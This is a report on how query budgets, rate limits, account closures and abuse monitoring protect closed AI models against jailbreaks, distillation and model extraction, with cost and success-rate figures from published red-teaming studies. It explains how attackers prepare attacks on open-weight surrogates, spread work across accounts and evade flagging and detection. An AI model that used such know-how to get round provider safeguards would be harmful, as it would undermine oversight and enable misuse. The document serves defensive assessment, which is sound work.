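# Query budgets and attack transfer: how well usage limits protect closed AI models

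## What a closed model API exposes, and to whom

A closed AI model is one whose developer keeps its weights private. The weights are the billions of numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how the model answers. Outsiders can use a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 or OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, only by sending it requests over the internet. Anyone can download, run and inspect the weights of an open-weight model, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

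Because every request to a closed model goes through the developer's servers, the developer can count requests, screen them, refuse some and close accounts. It can also set rate limits, which cap how many requests or tokens (words or pieces of words) an account may use in a given time. These measures restrict an attacker's query budget, which is the number of queries they can make before running out of money or time, reaching a limit or losing their accounts. A query here means one request and its answer, which companies sometimes call an "exchange".

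How much this protects a closed model depends on how much of the attack has to be run against it. Some attacks need thousands or millions of responses from the target model. In others, the attacker can do most of the search on their own copy of an open-weight model and query the closed model only at the end. These attacks rely on transfer, which means that an attack found on one model also works on another.

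### What the provider sees

An API (application programming interface) lets one program use another. A customer's program sends the model's API some text, a few settings and a key that identifies the account. The provider's servers run the model and return an answer.

By default, OpenAI logs all use of its API to watch for abuse and keeps the logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law or the protection of its services requires it. The logs may contain prompts, responses and classifier outputs. A safeguard classifier is a separate model that screens requests or answers and blocks some or flags them as suspicious. A flagged request may count towards closing the account. Google keeps prompts, context and outputs from its Gemini API for 55 days, according to its *Abuse monitoring* policy. Automated systems scan the traffic, and staff may review a project that keeps looking suspicious. Google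 may then write to the customer, limit or suspend access, or as a last resort close the account.

Besides the text of prompts and responses, Google collects billing history, token counts for each prompt and response, safety-filter triggers, IP addresses and device identifiers, according to its *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service*. These details are most useful against a campaign, in which an attacker uses many accounts for one purpose. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how the company connected such accounts through IP addresses, request metadata, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. Cross-request detection, which judges many requests or accounts together, can catch activity that looks harmless one request at a time. But honest businesses also send large volumes of similar prompts, so a detector's false-positive rate, the share of legitimate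 requests it wrongly flags, limits how strict a provider can be.

Developers can monitor some customers less closely than others. OpenAI lets approved customers keep their content out of its abuse logs, but reserves the right to retain and review flagged content from particular customers when it needs to investigate or prevent severe risk. When customers use a model through another company's cloud, their traffic goes to a firm that did not build the model, so the developer may not see it. For two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Google contractually requires its cloud customers to let it share prompts and responses with Anthropic, and this data may be kept for up to 30 days.

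### What the user gets back

An API's interface is everything it accepts or returns, and it varies considerably between services. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) distinguishes two ways that query access can vary. The first is how much control users have over generation, such as how random the answer is. The second is how much they receive with each answer, which may be text alone, several alternative texts, or the probabilities that the model assigned to each token. Customers can use each extra number to judge the model's confidence, but attackers can also use it to learn about the model.

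Current models also write out their reasoning before they answer. Providers withhold this reasoning or return only a summary. OpenAI reports how many reasoning tokens a request used, and charges for them, but shows at most a summary of their content. Anthropic's *Thinking* documentation describes a similar arrangement, in which a second model writes the summary and no setting returns the original. Recent Claude models return the summary only if the customer asks for it.

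OpenAI and Anthropic can both give the customer an encrypted copy of the model's reasoning, which the customer's program can send back on the next turn so that the model can continue its reasoning. OpenAI discards the encrypted reasoning when a customer switches to a different model family, a less capable model or another organisation's account, and describes this as one of its safeguards against distillation. On several models, Anthropic may also refuse a request that tries to get the hidden reasoning into the visible answer, and its API has a refusal category for such requests.

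None of this applies to an open-weight model on the attacker's own hardware. No provider reads the prompts, no account can be closed, and the only limit on queries is computing time. NIST calls an attack black-box if the attacker knows little or nothing about the model beyond what queries reveal, and white-box if the attacker has full knowledge of it. An attacker who downloads the weights has most of that knowledge, although the training data may remain secret. The attacker can also change the model, for example by training it further to remove its refusals. A model that an attacker fully controls and uses as a stand-in for a closed one is called a surrogate model.

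### Three threats, three sizes of bill

Attackers want different things from a closed model, and the number of queries follows from the goal.

An attacker's smallest goal is to get help that the model should refuse, and an input that does this is called a jailbreak. NIST classifies jailbreaks under "misuse enablement", meaning attacks that get around the restrictions a system's owner has placed on its use. The attacker may need only one success, so the number of queries depends mainly on how many attempts fail first. If we simplify by assuming that each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, and the first success takes 1/*p* attempts on average. At a success rate of 1%, that means 100 attempts on average and about 300 for a 95% chance. Real attempts are not independent, because people learn from failures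 and some safeguards block a whole class of attempts at once, but the arithmetic shows why the number needed can range from a handful to many thousands.

It also matters whether the attacker wants one answer or a reusable jailbreak. A reusable jailbreak may take a long search to find, but each later use takes roughly one query. A provider that stops the search prevents all the later uses, while one that notices the jailbreak only after it spreads has to deal with many users who each send very few suspicious requests.

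Distillation is the training of one model on the outputs of another. Companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones; the threat is a rival who does it without permission. The rival needs a training set rather than a single answer, and each query yields roughly one example, so the cost grows with the size of the set. The campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in February 2026 ranged from over 150,000 exchanges to over 13 million. The individual prompts can be quite ordinary, so a safeguard classifier that looks for dangerous requests may not flag them. But the volume and repetition give the provider much more evidence of misuse than a single jailbreak would.

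In model extraction, the attacker tries to recover a model's parameters (the weights), its structure, or outputs that the provider hides. For parameters, the number of queries needed depends on how many unknown numbers the attacker wants and how much each answer reveals about them. A small model that returns precise probabilities may take few queries to extract. A model with billions of parameters that returns only text is far harder, and an attacker may have to settle for part of it. Hidden reasoning is different because the model writes new reasoning for every request. Recovering one example might take few queries, but collecting enough to train on takes closer to the number needed for distillation.

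### When a query budget binds

A query budget protects a model only against the part of an attack that must take place on that model. If an attack needs 10,000 attempts and the attacker can make 9,900 of them on a surrogate model, the provider's limit has to stop the last 100. The provider also sees only those 100, so transfer weakens detection as well as limits.

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, point out that a user can prepare a jailbreak on an open-weight surrogate and immediately apply it to a closed model. They also call transfer highly inconsistent, especially against models with heavy safety training. A provider therefore can't ignore jailbreaks developed on other models or assume that all of them will transfer, and any estimate needs a measured transfer rate for the models in question.

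Distillation and extraction leave less room for preparation than jailbreaks do. An attacker can write and test prompts on another model, but must query the closed model to get its answers or evidence about its parameters. Query limits should therefore constrain these attacks more than jailbreaks, though in practice this depends on how many accounts the attacker can obtain. For model extraction specifically, NIST cautions that motivated and well-resourced attackers can get around both query limits and the detection of suspicious queries.

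### How the problem arose

Both ideas come from work on classifiers, models that sort inputs such as photographs into categories. In 2013 two research groups, led by Christian Szegedy and Battista Biggio, independently found an effective way to compute small changes to an input that make a classifier mislabel it. According to NIST, their methods required white-box access. A company that kept its model on its own servers might therefore reasonably have thought the model was safe.

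Three papers from 2016 made that position hard to defend. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Nicolas Papernot and colleagues tested classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google. They sent each classifier 800 queries to train a substitute, now called a surrogate model. Their search for misleading inputs ran on the substitute, so it used no more queries and the hosts could not see it. The resulting inputs fooled the Amazon classifier 96.19% of the time and the Google classifier 88.94% of the time.

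The paper also describes a way to use fewer queries. In one calculation, choosing queries more selectively reduced the number needed for ten rounds of training from 102,400 to 3,600. Substitutes trained this way agreed with the target somewhat less often. A similar trade-off matters to providers now, because a tighter query budget may leave the attacker with a poorer surrogate but still not stop the attack.

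A companion paper, *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), found that misleading inputs also carried over between models built with different machine-learning techniques. The attacker did not have to know what kind of model the company was running, so keeping the design secret was a weaker defence than it had seemed.

Later that year, in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Florian Tramèr and colleagues showed how to copy models hosted by Amazon and BigML, a machine-learning company. Both services returned confidence scores along with their predictions. For some simple models, each score gives an equation in the unknown parameters, and an attacker with enough equations can solve for them. Returning less information helped, but an attacker who saw only the predicted label could still train a copy, in a less efficient but still potentially harmful attack. Today's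 providers also return less information when they replace a model's reasoning with a summary.

The early query counts do not apply to language models. A classifier picks from a fixed list of labels, so an attack only has to change the label. A jailbreak has to produce a long, useful answer, often while getting past separate safeguard classifiers. Copying a language model also requires reproducing far more behaviour than copying a small classifier.

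### The gap in late 2026

The strongest publicly available models are closed, and the best open-weight models are some months behind. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 led a common capability index with 368 points on 3 December 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337, a level a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

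Other measurements give a somewhat wider gap. Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged closed ones by an average of four months between January and late May 2026, using a lenient test that counted an open-weight model as level with a closed one unless the closed one was significantly better. Requiring a strictly higher score raised the lag to six months. Epoch thinks its estimate may be too low, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests and closed developers do not always release their best models. For cyber capabilities, where misuse is a particular worry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) puts the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, 6 to 7 months behind.

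A short lag between closed and open-weight models gives attackers capable surrogates, although models with similar scores may not share weaknesses. It also makes jailbreaking a closed model less useful. If an open-weight model can already give the same dangerous help, an attacker can remove its refusals and has little reason to query the closed one. Query limits matter most for abilities that only closed models have, and these estimates suggest that an ability stays exclusive to them for three to seven months after its public release.

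## Stating the threat: what to count and against whom

Nobody can test a provider's claim that its rate limits stop people from jailbreaking its model until the claim specifies who is trying, how much they can spend, and whether they want one harmful answer or a reusable jailbreak. An assessor should settle these points before measuring anything, because after seeing the results they can usually pick some attacker whom the limits appear to stop.

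The first step in the UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* is to state what the safeguards must prevent, preferably with the threat actors and any assumptions, before gathering evidence. NIST's draft guideline *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) recommends that developers write "threat profiles" before they train a model. Each profile names the people who might misuse the model, the chain of tasks they would have to complete, the tasks the model could help with, and the resulting harm. A criminal organisation and a nation state get separate profiles even if both want the same capability, such as automated discovery of software flaws, because they may use it differently.

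To judge query limits, an assessor also needs to know what kind of access the attacker has and how much of it. In a presentation on NIST's work, Vassilev lists query access among an attacker's capabilities, alongside control over the training data, the model or its source code. But query access can mean fifty queries or fifty million. A testable claim might be that a criminal group with $50,000 and three months could not use the public text-only API and any open-weight model now available to find a reusable jailbreak for writing malicious software. The claim may become false if the group has a year or if the API returns token probabilities.

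### Six quantities

An assessor should record six things separately.

| Quantity | What to record | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to the target | Every answer the closed model generates for the attacker | Rate limits and API prices |
| Flagged queries | Queries that a safeguard marks as suspicious | How many flags the provider tolerates |
| Accounts | Every account the attacker uses, including closed ones | The price of a new account and the checks on opening one |
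| Money | API fees, accounts, hardware and wages | The attacker's funds |
| Elapsed time | Days from the start of the attack to success | The attacker's deadline, and changes to the model or its safeguards |
| Offline work | Queries to, and training of, models the attacker controls | Hardware and skill |

The first row refers to answers because some APIs return several for one request, and each gives the attacker another chance. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) counts every response in a batch as its own call to the target. It puts calls to the attacker's own helper model in a different total, because combining them would hide the different constraints on the two kinds of call.

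An attack's total number of queries doesn't show how many were flagged. One attack might send a million ordinary-looking queries and draw no flags, while another sends 2,000 queries and has 1,500 flagged. The second attack uses 500 times fewer queries, but the attacker may lose hundreds of accounts, whereas the first attack may lead to no account closures. A rate limit would mainly slow the first attack, and closing accounts after a few flags would mainly hinder the second.

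Money is a convenient single measure because most of the other quantities have a price. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) used tests at the research organisation FAR.AI to estimate the cost of finding a "universal" jailbreak, meaning one that works on more than 75% of the test requests in at least one dangerous field, such as chemical weapons. The estimated cost was about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimate that if one exists, finding it would cost an attacker over $14,200.

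These figures are based on the number of tokens used and the API price. They exclude the cost of replacing closed accounts and assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, so Timm and colleagues offer them for comparing models, not as the price an attacker without those tools would pay. The estimate also depends on how efficiently the attacker works. For cyberattack requests to Gemini 3.1 Pro, it is $581 if the attacker discards weak candidates early and about $6,200 if the attacker tests every candidate in full.

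### Why a flagged query costs more

Earlier research compared attacks by total queries, which makes sense if the attacker pays the same fee for each query. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that this is the wrong measure for a system meant to catch forbidden material. Their main example is a social media site that filters out nude images. Uploading a harmless photo costs a user almost nothing, but whenever the filter catches a nude image, the site may slow down, suspend or close the account. Getting another account costs the attacker far more than another upload.

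They propose a cost measure with two terms:

cost = (all queries × *b*) + (flagged queries × *f*)

Here *b* is the base cost of any query and *f* is the extra cost of a flag, which they expect to be much larger. Both costs vary between services and are hard to estimate, so they recommend that researchers report the two counts separately so others can apply their own cost estimates.

To estimate the ratio roughly, they looked at the published rules of Facebook and Twitter in 2023. Facebook stopped an account from posting for a day after seven violations and for 30 days after ten, but it let users upload 1,000 photos to a single album. They concluded that one account could probably make 1,000 to 10,000 times as many ordinary queries as flagged ones.

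Counting flagged queries instead of all queries can change which attack looks more efficient. Debenedetti and colleagues ran two attacks on a commercial nudity detector. One typically needed 225 queries, 172 of which were flagged. The other needed 311 queries, but only 79 were flagged. If each account could be used until its seventh flag, as under Facebook's rule, the first attack would need about 25 accounts and the second about 12. This assumes that the attacker switches accounts after the seventh flag instead of waiting a day. An attacker who waited could use fewer accounts but would need more time.

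Later work questions both terms. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) objects that ordinary queries are not free, and that some attacks designed to avoid flags made millions of ordinary queries for every hundred flagged ones. The formula can account for this if *b* is set realistically. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) argues that even a few hundred flags are plenty to alert a defender. The formula gives the three-hundredth flag the same weight as the first, but in practice a cluster of flags might start an investigation that ends the whole campaign. The measure also leaves out cross-request detection, as Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge.

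An image filter's verdict is the flag, and the attacker sees it. Counting a language model's refusals, however, may give the wrong number of flags, because the model can refuse a request that no safeguard has flagged, and a safeguard can flag a request without telling the user. An outside assessor may therefore need the provider's logs to count flags correctly.

### How the interface changes the count

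Some attacks need more queries when an API returns less information. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) measured this on an image classifier. The goal in every attack was to alter a photo slightly so that the classifier gave it a particular wrong label.

| What the attacker saw | Median queries per image | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
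| Probabilities for all labels | 11,550 | 99.2% |
| The top label and its probability | 49,624 | 93.6% |
| The top label only | 2.7 million | 90% |

Hiding the probabilities made the attack take more than 200 times as many queries, but it still worked on nine images in ten. Ilyas and colleagues point out that a query limit may be a limit on time or money. They cite the image-recognition company Clarifai, which charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries after the first 2,500. At that rate, the three median query counts would cost roughly $28, $119 and $6,500 per image. A price of $6,500 would deter someone who wanted to alter thousands of images, but perhaps not someone with a strong reason to alter one.

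Like the 2016 counts, these numbers don't carry over to language models. For language models, withholding token probabilities should help most against model extraction. It should help less against distillation, since a rival can train on the text alone, or against a jailbreak, where the attacker wants the text itself.

The number of queries an attack needs can also depend on the API's features. Some APIs allow prefilling, in which the customer writes the first words of the model's answer. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, include such features in their description of an attacker, alongside the number of queries and the number of different prompts available. They note that DeepSeek supports prefilling, while Anthropic removed it starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Many providers have also restricted access to token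 probabilities. A query count from one version of an API may therefore be wrong for the next, so an assessor should record the model version and settings with it.

### Three attackers

The lone user has one or a few accounts, perhaps a few hundred dollars, and days or weeks. Timm and colleagues mention individuals who used AI models to plan shootings and bombings. Such a user may need only a few answers and may never search for a jailbreak, because they can copy a published one or try another company's model with weaker safeguards. Rate limits do little to stop them, since a few dozen queries fit within any limit that ordinary customers would accept. Closing the account after a few flags can work better, especially if the user can't easily open another.

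A funded criminal group can pay for accounts, rented hardware and several people's time over some months. It has more reason to look for a reusable jailbreak, because a $20,000 search costs $2 per use if the group uses the jailbreak 10,000 times. For this attacker, the assessor should focus most on how many flags the search draws after any preparation on open-weight models, and how much it costs to replace the accounts.

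A rival laboratory has engineers, money and its own computing cluster. Libon and colleagues treat all local computation as free when they model distillation, an assumption that fits a laboratory much better than a lone user. The laboratory needs many queries, but most look ordinary, so few may be flagged. Its main constraints are likely to be accounts, rate limits and time. Delay makes the stolen answers less valuable because open-weight models catch up within months.

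Unlike an anonymous criminal, a laboratory is also publicly known and may face legal action, so it has reason to hide where its queries come from. Libon and colleagues report OpenAI's allegation that DeepSeek sent queries through third-party routers to avoid detection.

### An example with 10,000 flags

Suppose, using invented figures, that an attack draws 10,000 flags and the provider closes each account after 10 flags. The attack then uses up 10,000 ÷ 10 = 1,000 accounts. If it also makes 100,000 queries at one cent each, the queries cost $1,000. The total cost then depends mostly on the price of a replacement account.

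| Price of a replacement account | Cost of 1,000 accounts | Cost of queries | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| $20 | $20,000 | $1,000 | $21,000 |
| $500 | $500,000 | $1,000 | $501,000 |

A lone user with $500 can't afford the attack at any of these prices. A criminal group with $50,000 can afford it if accounts cost no more than $49 each. A laboratory with $5 million could pay for all three versions, and accounts would have to cost about $5,000 each to put the attack beyond its budget. So the protection a closure rule provides can depend heavily on the attacker's budget.

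If accounts cost $1 each, closing them after 5 flags instead of 10 would raise the total from $2,000 to $3,000. Keeping the limit at 10 but making accounts cost $20 to replace would raise it to $21,000. A stricter limit also catches more honest customers. If the safeguard wrongly flags one legitimate request in a thousand, a business that sends 10,000 of them will get 10 false flags on average. Even the original rule would close many such accounts unless the provider adjusted for volume or had someone review them.

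Three other assumptions affect the result:

- **Time.** If the attacker can open only 20 accounts a day, getting 1,000 takes 50 days, however cheap they are.
- **Links between accounts.** If one closure leads the provider to other accounts with the same payment card, the attacker loses some before they have drawn 10 flags and needs more than 1,000.
- **Offline work.** If the attacker can move nine-tenths of the flagged attempts to a surrogate model, and the result transfers, 100 accounts are enough.

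### Common errors

The most common mistake is probably to treat a per-account limit as a limit on the whole attack. If each account is limited to 1,000 queries a day, an attacker with 200 accounts can make 200,000 queries a day.

Query budgets in research papers can cause a similar confusion. According to *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2020), a query budget in this field usually means the most queries an attack may make per input before it counts as a failure. An experiment on 500 images with a budget of 1,000 could therefore use up to 500,000 queries. Readers can also overcount by multiplying the queries needed to find a reusable jailbreak by the number of times someone uses it, although the attacker only has to find it once.

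Medians can also mislead. If a provider capped each attacker at the median number of queries in an experiment, about half the successful attacks would still fit under the cap. An attacker who needs only one success, on any case, can concentrate on the easy ones.

Future attacks may need fewer queries than published counts suggest. The first attack that used only a classifier's decisions took over 100,000 queries to work reliably, according to Debenedetti and colleagues, and later researchers cut this by a factor of 10 to 1,000. An assessor should expect today's counts to fall too, and leave a margin.

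A red team, the testers who play the attacker, may differ from the attacker in the threat statement. NIST advises developers to compare the two groups' expertise, resources and time, and to make up for any shortfall by giving the testers more access or an easier task. It also suggests waiving the terms of service for the testers, which is sensible, but testers who can't be banned never have to replace a banned account. The assessor should have them log every flag, then work out how many accounts a real attacker would have lost.

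## How many queries a jailbreak search needs

Published query counts for jailbreaks range from one to hundreds of thousands. Much of that spread comes from researchers measuring different things. Some stop at a single forbidden answer, while others look for a jailbreak they can reuse. The target also varies, from a bare model to one behind several safeguards.

Most papers report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests in a test set for which the attack obtained a harmful answer. This rate means little without the query budget. Two attacks can both have a success rate of 90%, but one that succeeds at the first try is a much greater threat than one that needs 1,000 tries per request.

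The query budget can change which attack looks stronger. He et al. compared two attacks, TAP and Best-of-N, on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta. TAP uses a helper model to write and revise the attempts, while Best-of-N keeps trying random variations. With five queries per request, TAP succeeded on 60.5% of requests and Best-of-N on 43.5%. With 100 queries, Best-of-N succeeded on 96% and TAP on 91.5%.

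### Counting calls to the target

He and colleagues therefore give every attack the same number of queries to the target model. They give three reasons for comparing attacks by query count. Every attack on a closed model has to query it, whereas only some use a helper model. Providers restrict access to the target through rate limits and account closures. And a tester can count queries even if the provider reveals nothing about how the model runs.

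In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) prefer to count computation, the total number of arithmetic operations an attack uses. They point out that this total can vary by orders of magnitude between attacks, so two attacks with the same number of queries can require very different amounts of effort. In reply, He and colleagues say that outsiders can't measure a closed model's computation. For judging a provider's limits, the query count seems the better measure, because the provider can't control what runs on the attacker's hardware. Computation is more useful for working out whether the attacker can afford the search.

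The comparison covered 11 published attacks. Three use fixed, handwritten templates, seven use a helper model, and one is Best-of-N. The targets were two Llama 3.1 models, two of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, and GPT-4o, a closed model from 2024. Each attack could make up to 100 queries per harmful request and stopped at its first success. Refusals, blocked answers and warm-up queries all counted toward this limit. The requests came from two public test sets, HarmBench and JailbreakBench, and the classifier Llama Guard 4 judged the answers.

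### Reading a curve of success against budget

The table shows the success rates of four attacks at different query budgets, where a budget is the number of queries allowed per request. Each rate is an average over the five models on JailbreakBench. PAIR is another attack that uses a helper model, and the "leading attack" is the one with the highest success rate at every budget.

| Queries allowed per request | Leading attack | TAP | Best-of-N | PAIR |
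|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.4% | 16.4% | 9.2% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 83.8% | 36.4% | 27.2% | 29.8% |
| 10 | 92.4% | 45.2% | 38.4% | 36.8% |
| 30 | 97.8% | 59.6% | 59.6% | 43.0% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 71.6% | 78.6% | 54.4% |

A curve like this can't fall, because a budget of 30 queries includes everything the attack achieved in its first 10. The effect of a provider's limit depends on how steeply the curve is still rising at that point. Cutting the budget from 100 queries to 10 would lower Best-of-N's success rate from 78.6% to 38.4%. The same cut would barely affect the leading attack, which would still succeed on 92.4% of requests. Many honest users send more than ten messages in one sitting, so no rate limit that customers would tolerate could stop that attack on these models.

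The curves also show that the one-query success rate is not enough to calculate a query budget. Best-of-N succeeded on 9.2% of requests with one query. If every attempt on every request had an independent 9.2% chance, ten attempts would succeed on about 62% of requests and 100 attempts on nearly all. The measured rates were 38.4% and 78.6%. Some requests are probably much harder than others, so the easy ones succeed early and the attacker uses most of the queries on the rest.

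*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this pattern to predict query budgets. The method uses a small number of attempts to estimate how the success rate will grow with more, then calculates how many attempts would reach a chosen rate, such as 90%. Two attackers with similar success on the first try can need very different budgets to reach the same rate. The method could save an assessor many queries, but Feng and colleagues tested it on only one set of requests and left out the most expensive models of the time, such as GPT-5.2, because of the cost.

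Average query counts also depend on how failed requests are counted. On HarmBench, Best-of-N averaged 64 queries per request against GPT-4o. But 45.5% of requests failed, and He and colleagues count each of those as 100 queries because the attack stopped there. The successful requests therefore averaged about 34 queries. The failed ones would have taken more than 100, but nobody knows how many more.

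An attack that sends few queries to the target may also make many calls to other models. To succeed on 60% of requests to Llama 3.1 8B, the leading attack needed only one query to the target per request, but it first made about 17 calls to its helper model. PAIR needed up to 13 queries to the target and about seven helper calls. The target's provider would therefore see far fewer queries from the leading attack, even though that attack made more helper calls. Preparing an attack on a surrogate model can further reduce the number of queries the provider sees.

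The exact rankings are less certain than the general pattern. The margins of error overlap for some attacks, and replacing the helper model with another of similar size changed one attack's average success on JailbreakBench by 10.8 percentage points. The measure also leaves out the length and price of each query and the time people spent writing templates.

He and colleagues also did not cover attacks that unfold over a conversation. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* compares single messages with conversations on 15 models. The success rate rose from 2.19% with single messages to 11.16% with conversations for Claude Opus 4.5, and from 2.74% to 24.68% for GPT-5.4. For Amazon's three Nova models, the rate was lower with conversations. Where the rate rose, part of the increase comes from a larger query budget, because a conversation of ten messages uses ten queries.

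### One answer or a universal jailbreak

All the counts so far are for one forbidden answer, and each request needs a new search, so an attacker who wants many answers needs many more queries. Running Best-of-N on all 200 HarmBench requests to GPT-4o took an average of 64 queries per request, or about 12,800 in total, and 91 requests still went unanswered.

A universal jailbreak avoids the repeated searches, but it is harder to find and recognise because the attacker has to try each candidate on a range of requests. The FAR.AI tests by Timm and colleagues give some idea of how many queries their dollar estimates are based on.

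The researchers assembled 1,000 candidate jailbreaks at random from known components and tried each on 40 harmful requests, eight in each of five fields. Candidates that succeeded on at least half of the requests in a field were tried on 24 more in that field. Those that passed this second stage went on to a full set of 72 requests, where they had to reach a 75% success rate to count as universal. On Grok 4.5, 63 candidates were universal in at least one field, and on Gemini 3.1 Pro, 18 were.

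That is one in 16 for Grok and one in 56 for Gemini. At 40 queries per candidate, the first stage would take about 640 queries to find one on Grok and 2,200 on Gemini. Confirming the promising candidates would take some more. These figures are rough because some candidates used a follow-up message, and an attacker interested in only one field could skip the other four.

An experienced tester needs far fewer queries. One such tester assembled another 500 candidates from components that tend to work in practice. Of these, 385 were universal in at least one field on Grok 4.5 and 231 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. At those rates, a tester would need to try only one or two candidates on average, which takes fewer than 100 first-stage queries. For models this weak, a query limit offers almost no protection against a skilled attacker, and the dollar estimates from random search overstate what the attack would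 cost that attacker.

Neither set contained a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Finding none among 1,000 random candidates is still consistent, at 95% confidence, with a rate as high as three in 1,000. At that rate, a random search would need about 330 candidates, or 13,000 first-stage queries, to find one. It could need many more queries, or there might be no universal jailbreaks of this kind to find.

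Two features of the tests could make models look safer than they are. In a check of 600 attempts, the automated judges missed about 24% of the successful jailbreaks that people had identified. Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adapt to the target's answers, which many serious attackers would use.

### How safeguards change the count

Newer closed models are harder to jailbreak than those in He and colleagues' main comparison, but they can still be jailbroken. In a separate test with 20 queries per request, the researchers ran four of the existing attacks on two open-weight models and three newer closed ones. The best of the four succeeded on 96% of requests to gpt-oss-20b and 83% to gpt-oss-120b. On the closed models, it succeeded on 54% of requests to Gemini 3.1 Pro, 50% to GPT-5 and 43% to Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers' own attack did better on all three closed models,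 so these percentages aren't upper limits.

Training a model to refuse more reliably can considerably raise the number of queries a jailbreak needs. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports a refusal rate of 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra on the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, the first success would take on average about 12 tries on Astra, which is still very few, and between two and three on Sol. The real gap could be larger or smaller, because OpenAI published the percentages without saying how many queries each attack was allowed, and the tests may not resemble what a determined attacker would do.

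OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* says that Astra can refuse a wider range of requests from users whom the company has flagged as potentially high risk. An attacker with a flagged account may therefore need more queries than one with a new account, and a test from a trusted account could underestimate the number needed. OpenAI also tests new models against jailbreaks from earlier rounds, so a query count for a jailbreak that worked last year may be useless now.

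The number of universal jailbreaks can fall for one kind of misuse and rise for another, which a single count for the whole model would hide. When Timm and colleagues compared Grok 4.3 with Grok 4.5, the number of universal jailbreaks for biology among the tester's 500 candidates fell from ten to zero. In the other four fields, the newer model had about as many as the older one, or more.

Separate safeguard classifiers can make a search take many more queries, because the attacker has to get past them as well as the model. In February 2026, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that an automated search against a deployed safeguard classifier took about 660,000 queries and triggered many flags. They expect monitoring across requests to catch such a search.

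### How long experts need

AISI also measures how many hours its own specialists need to find a universal jailbreak. Hours are a poor guide to the number of queries, since an expert may think for a long time between attempts, but they reflect skill and labour that query counts leave out. To meet AISI's high standard, the jailbreak has to work reliably and produce answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

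The best-known figures come from AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), which compares the biological safeguards of two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness in the earlier system. Breaking the later one required a new jailbreak and over seven hours of work, about 40 times the effort. AISI expects a novice would need far longer. Still, it had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested.

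Most of the improvement was in biology, which companies defend more heavily than almost anything else. Other kinds of misuse were often much easier, even on the same model. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by Xander Davies of AISI, the time needed to jailbreak the latest models also varied by company, from about 30 minutes for some to five hours for others.

AISI had not listed a second edition of its trends report by late October 2026, but there are later figures for individual models. In AISI's tests of GPT-5.5 in spring 2026, developing a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied took six hours, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, and AISI could not verify how well the final version worked. AISI also found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of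 testing GPT-5.6 before launch, some within hours, according to OpenAI's system card as cited by the security vendor Penligent. OpenAI fixed those jailbreaks, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

The effort needed to find a jailbreak rose steeply between 2024 and 2025. The figures published since then don't show another jump of that size, but they can't show that progress has stopped, because the 2025 comparison concerned biology and the 2026 figures concern cyber misuse.

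In FAR.AI's tests, Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in any field, including cyber, while AISI's experts made one in six hours. OpenAI's updates may explain some of the difference, since FAR.AI ran its tests in July 2026. But AISI's experts could also adapt their approach after each answer, whereas FAR.AI tested a fixed set of attacks. Its failure to find a jailbreak is therefore weak evidence that a skilled person couldn't find one in a few hours. A criminal group could easily manage six or seven hours of expert work, provided its accounts aren't banned first.

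### When the target outgrows the attacker

Many automated attacks use one model to attack another, so the number of queries they need should depend on how good the attacking model is. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues tested this in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025), using more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models. The attackers were open-weight models whose refusals the researchers had removed, and the 29 targets included closed models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Each of four attacks had up to 25 attempts per harmful request, and the researchers kept the best result from the four.

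They measured general ability with MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test. Stronger attacking models succeeded more often, and success dropped sharply once the target's score exceeded the attacker's. To compare scores, they converted each one to log-odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*) for a score *p*, and took the difference between attacker and target as the capability gap. Their median curve for predicting success is

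log-odds of success = 1.73 × (capability gap) − 0.79

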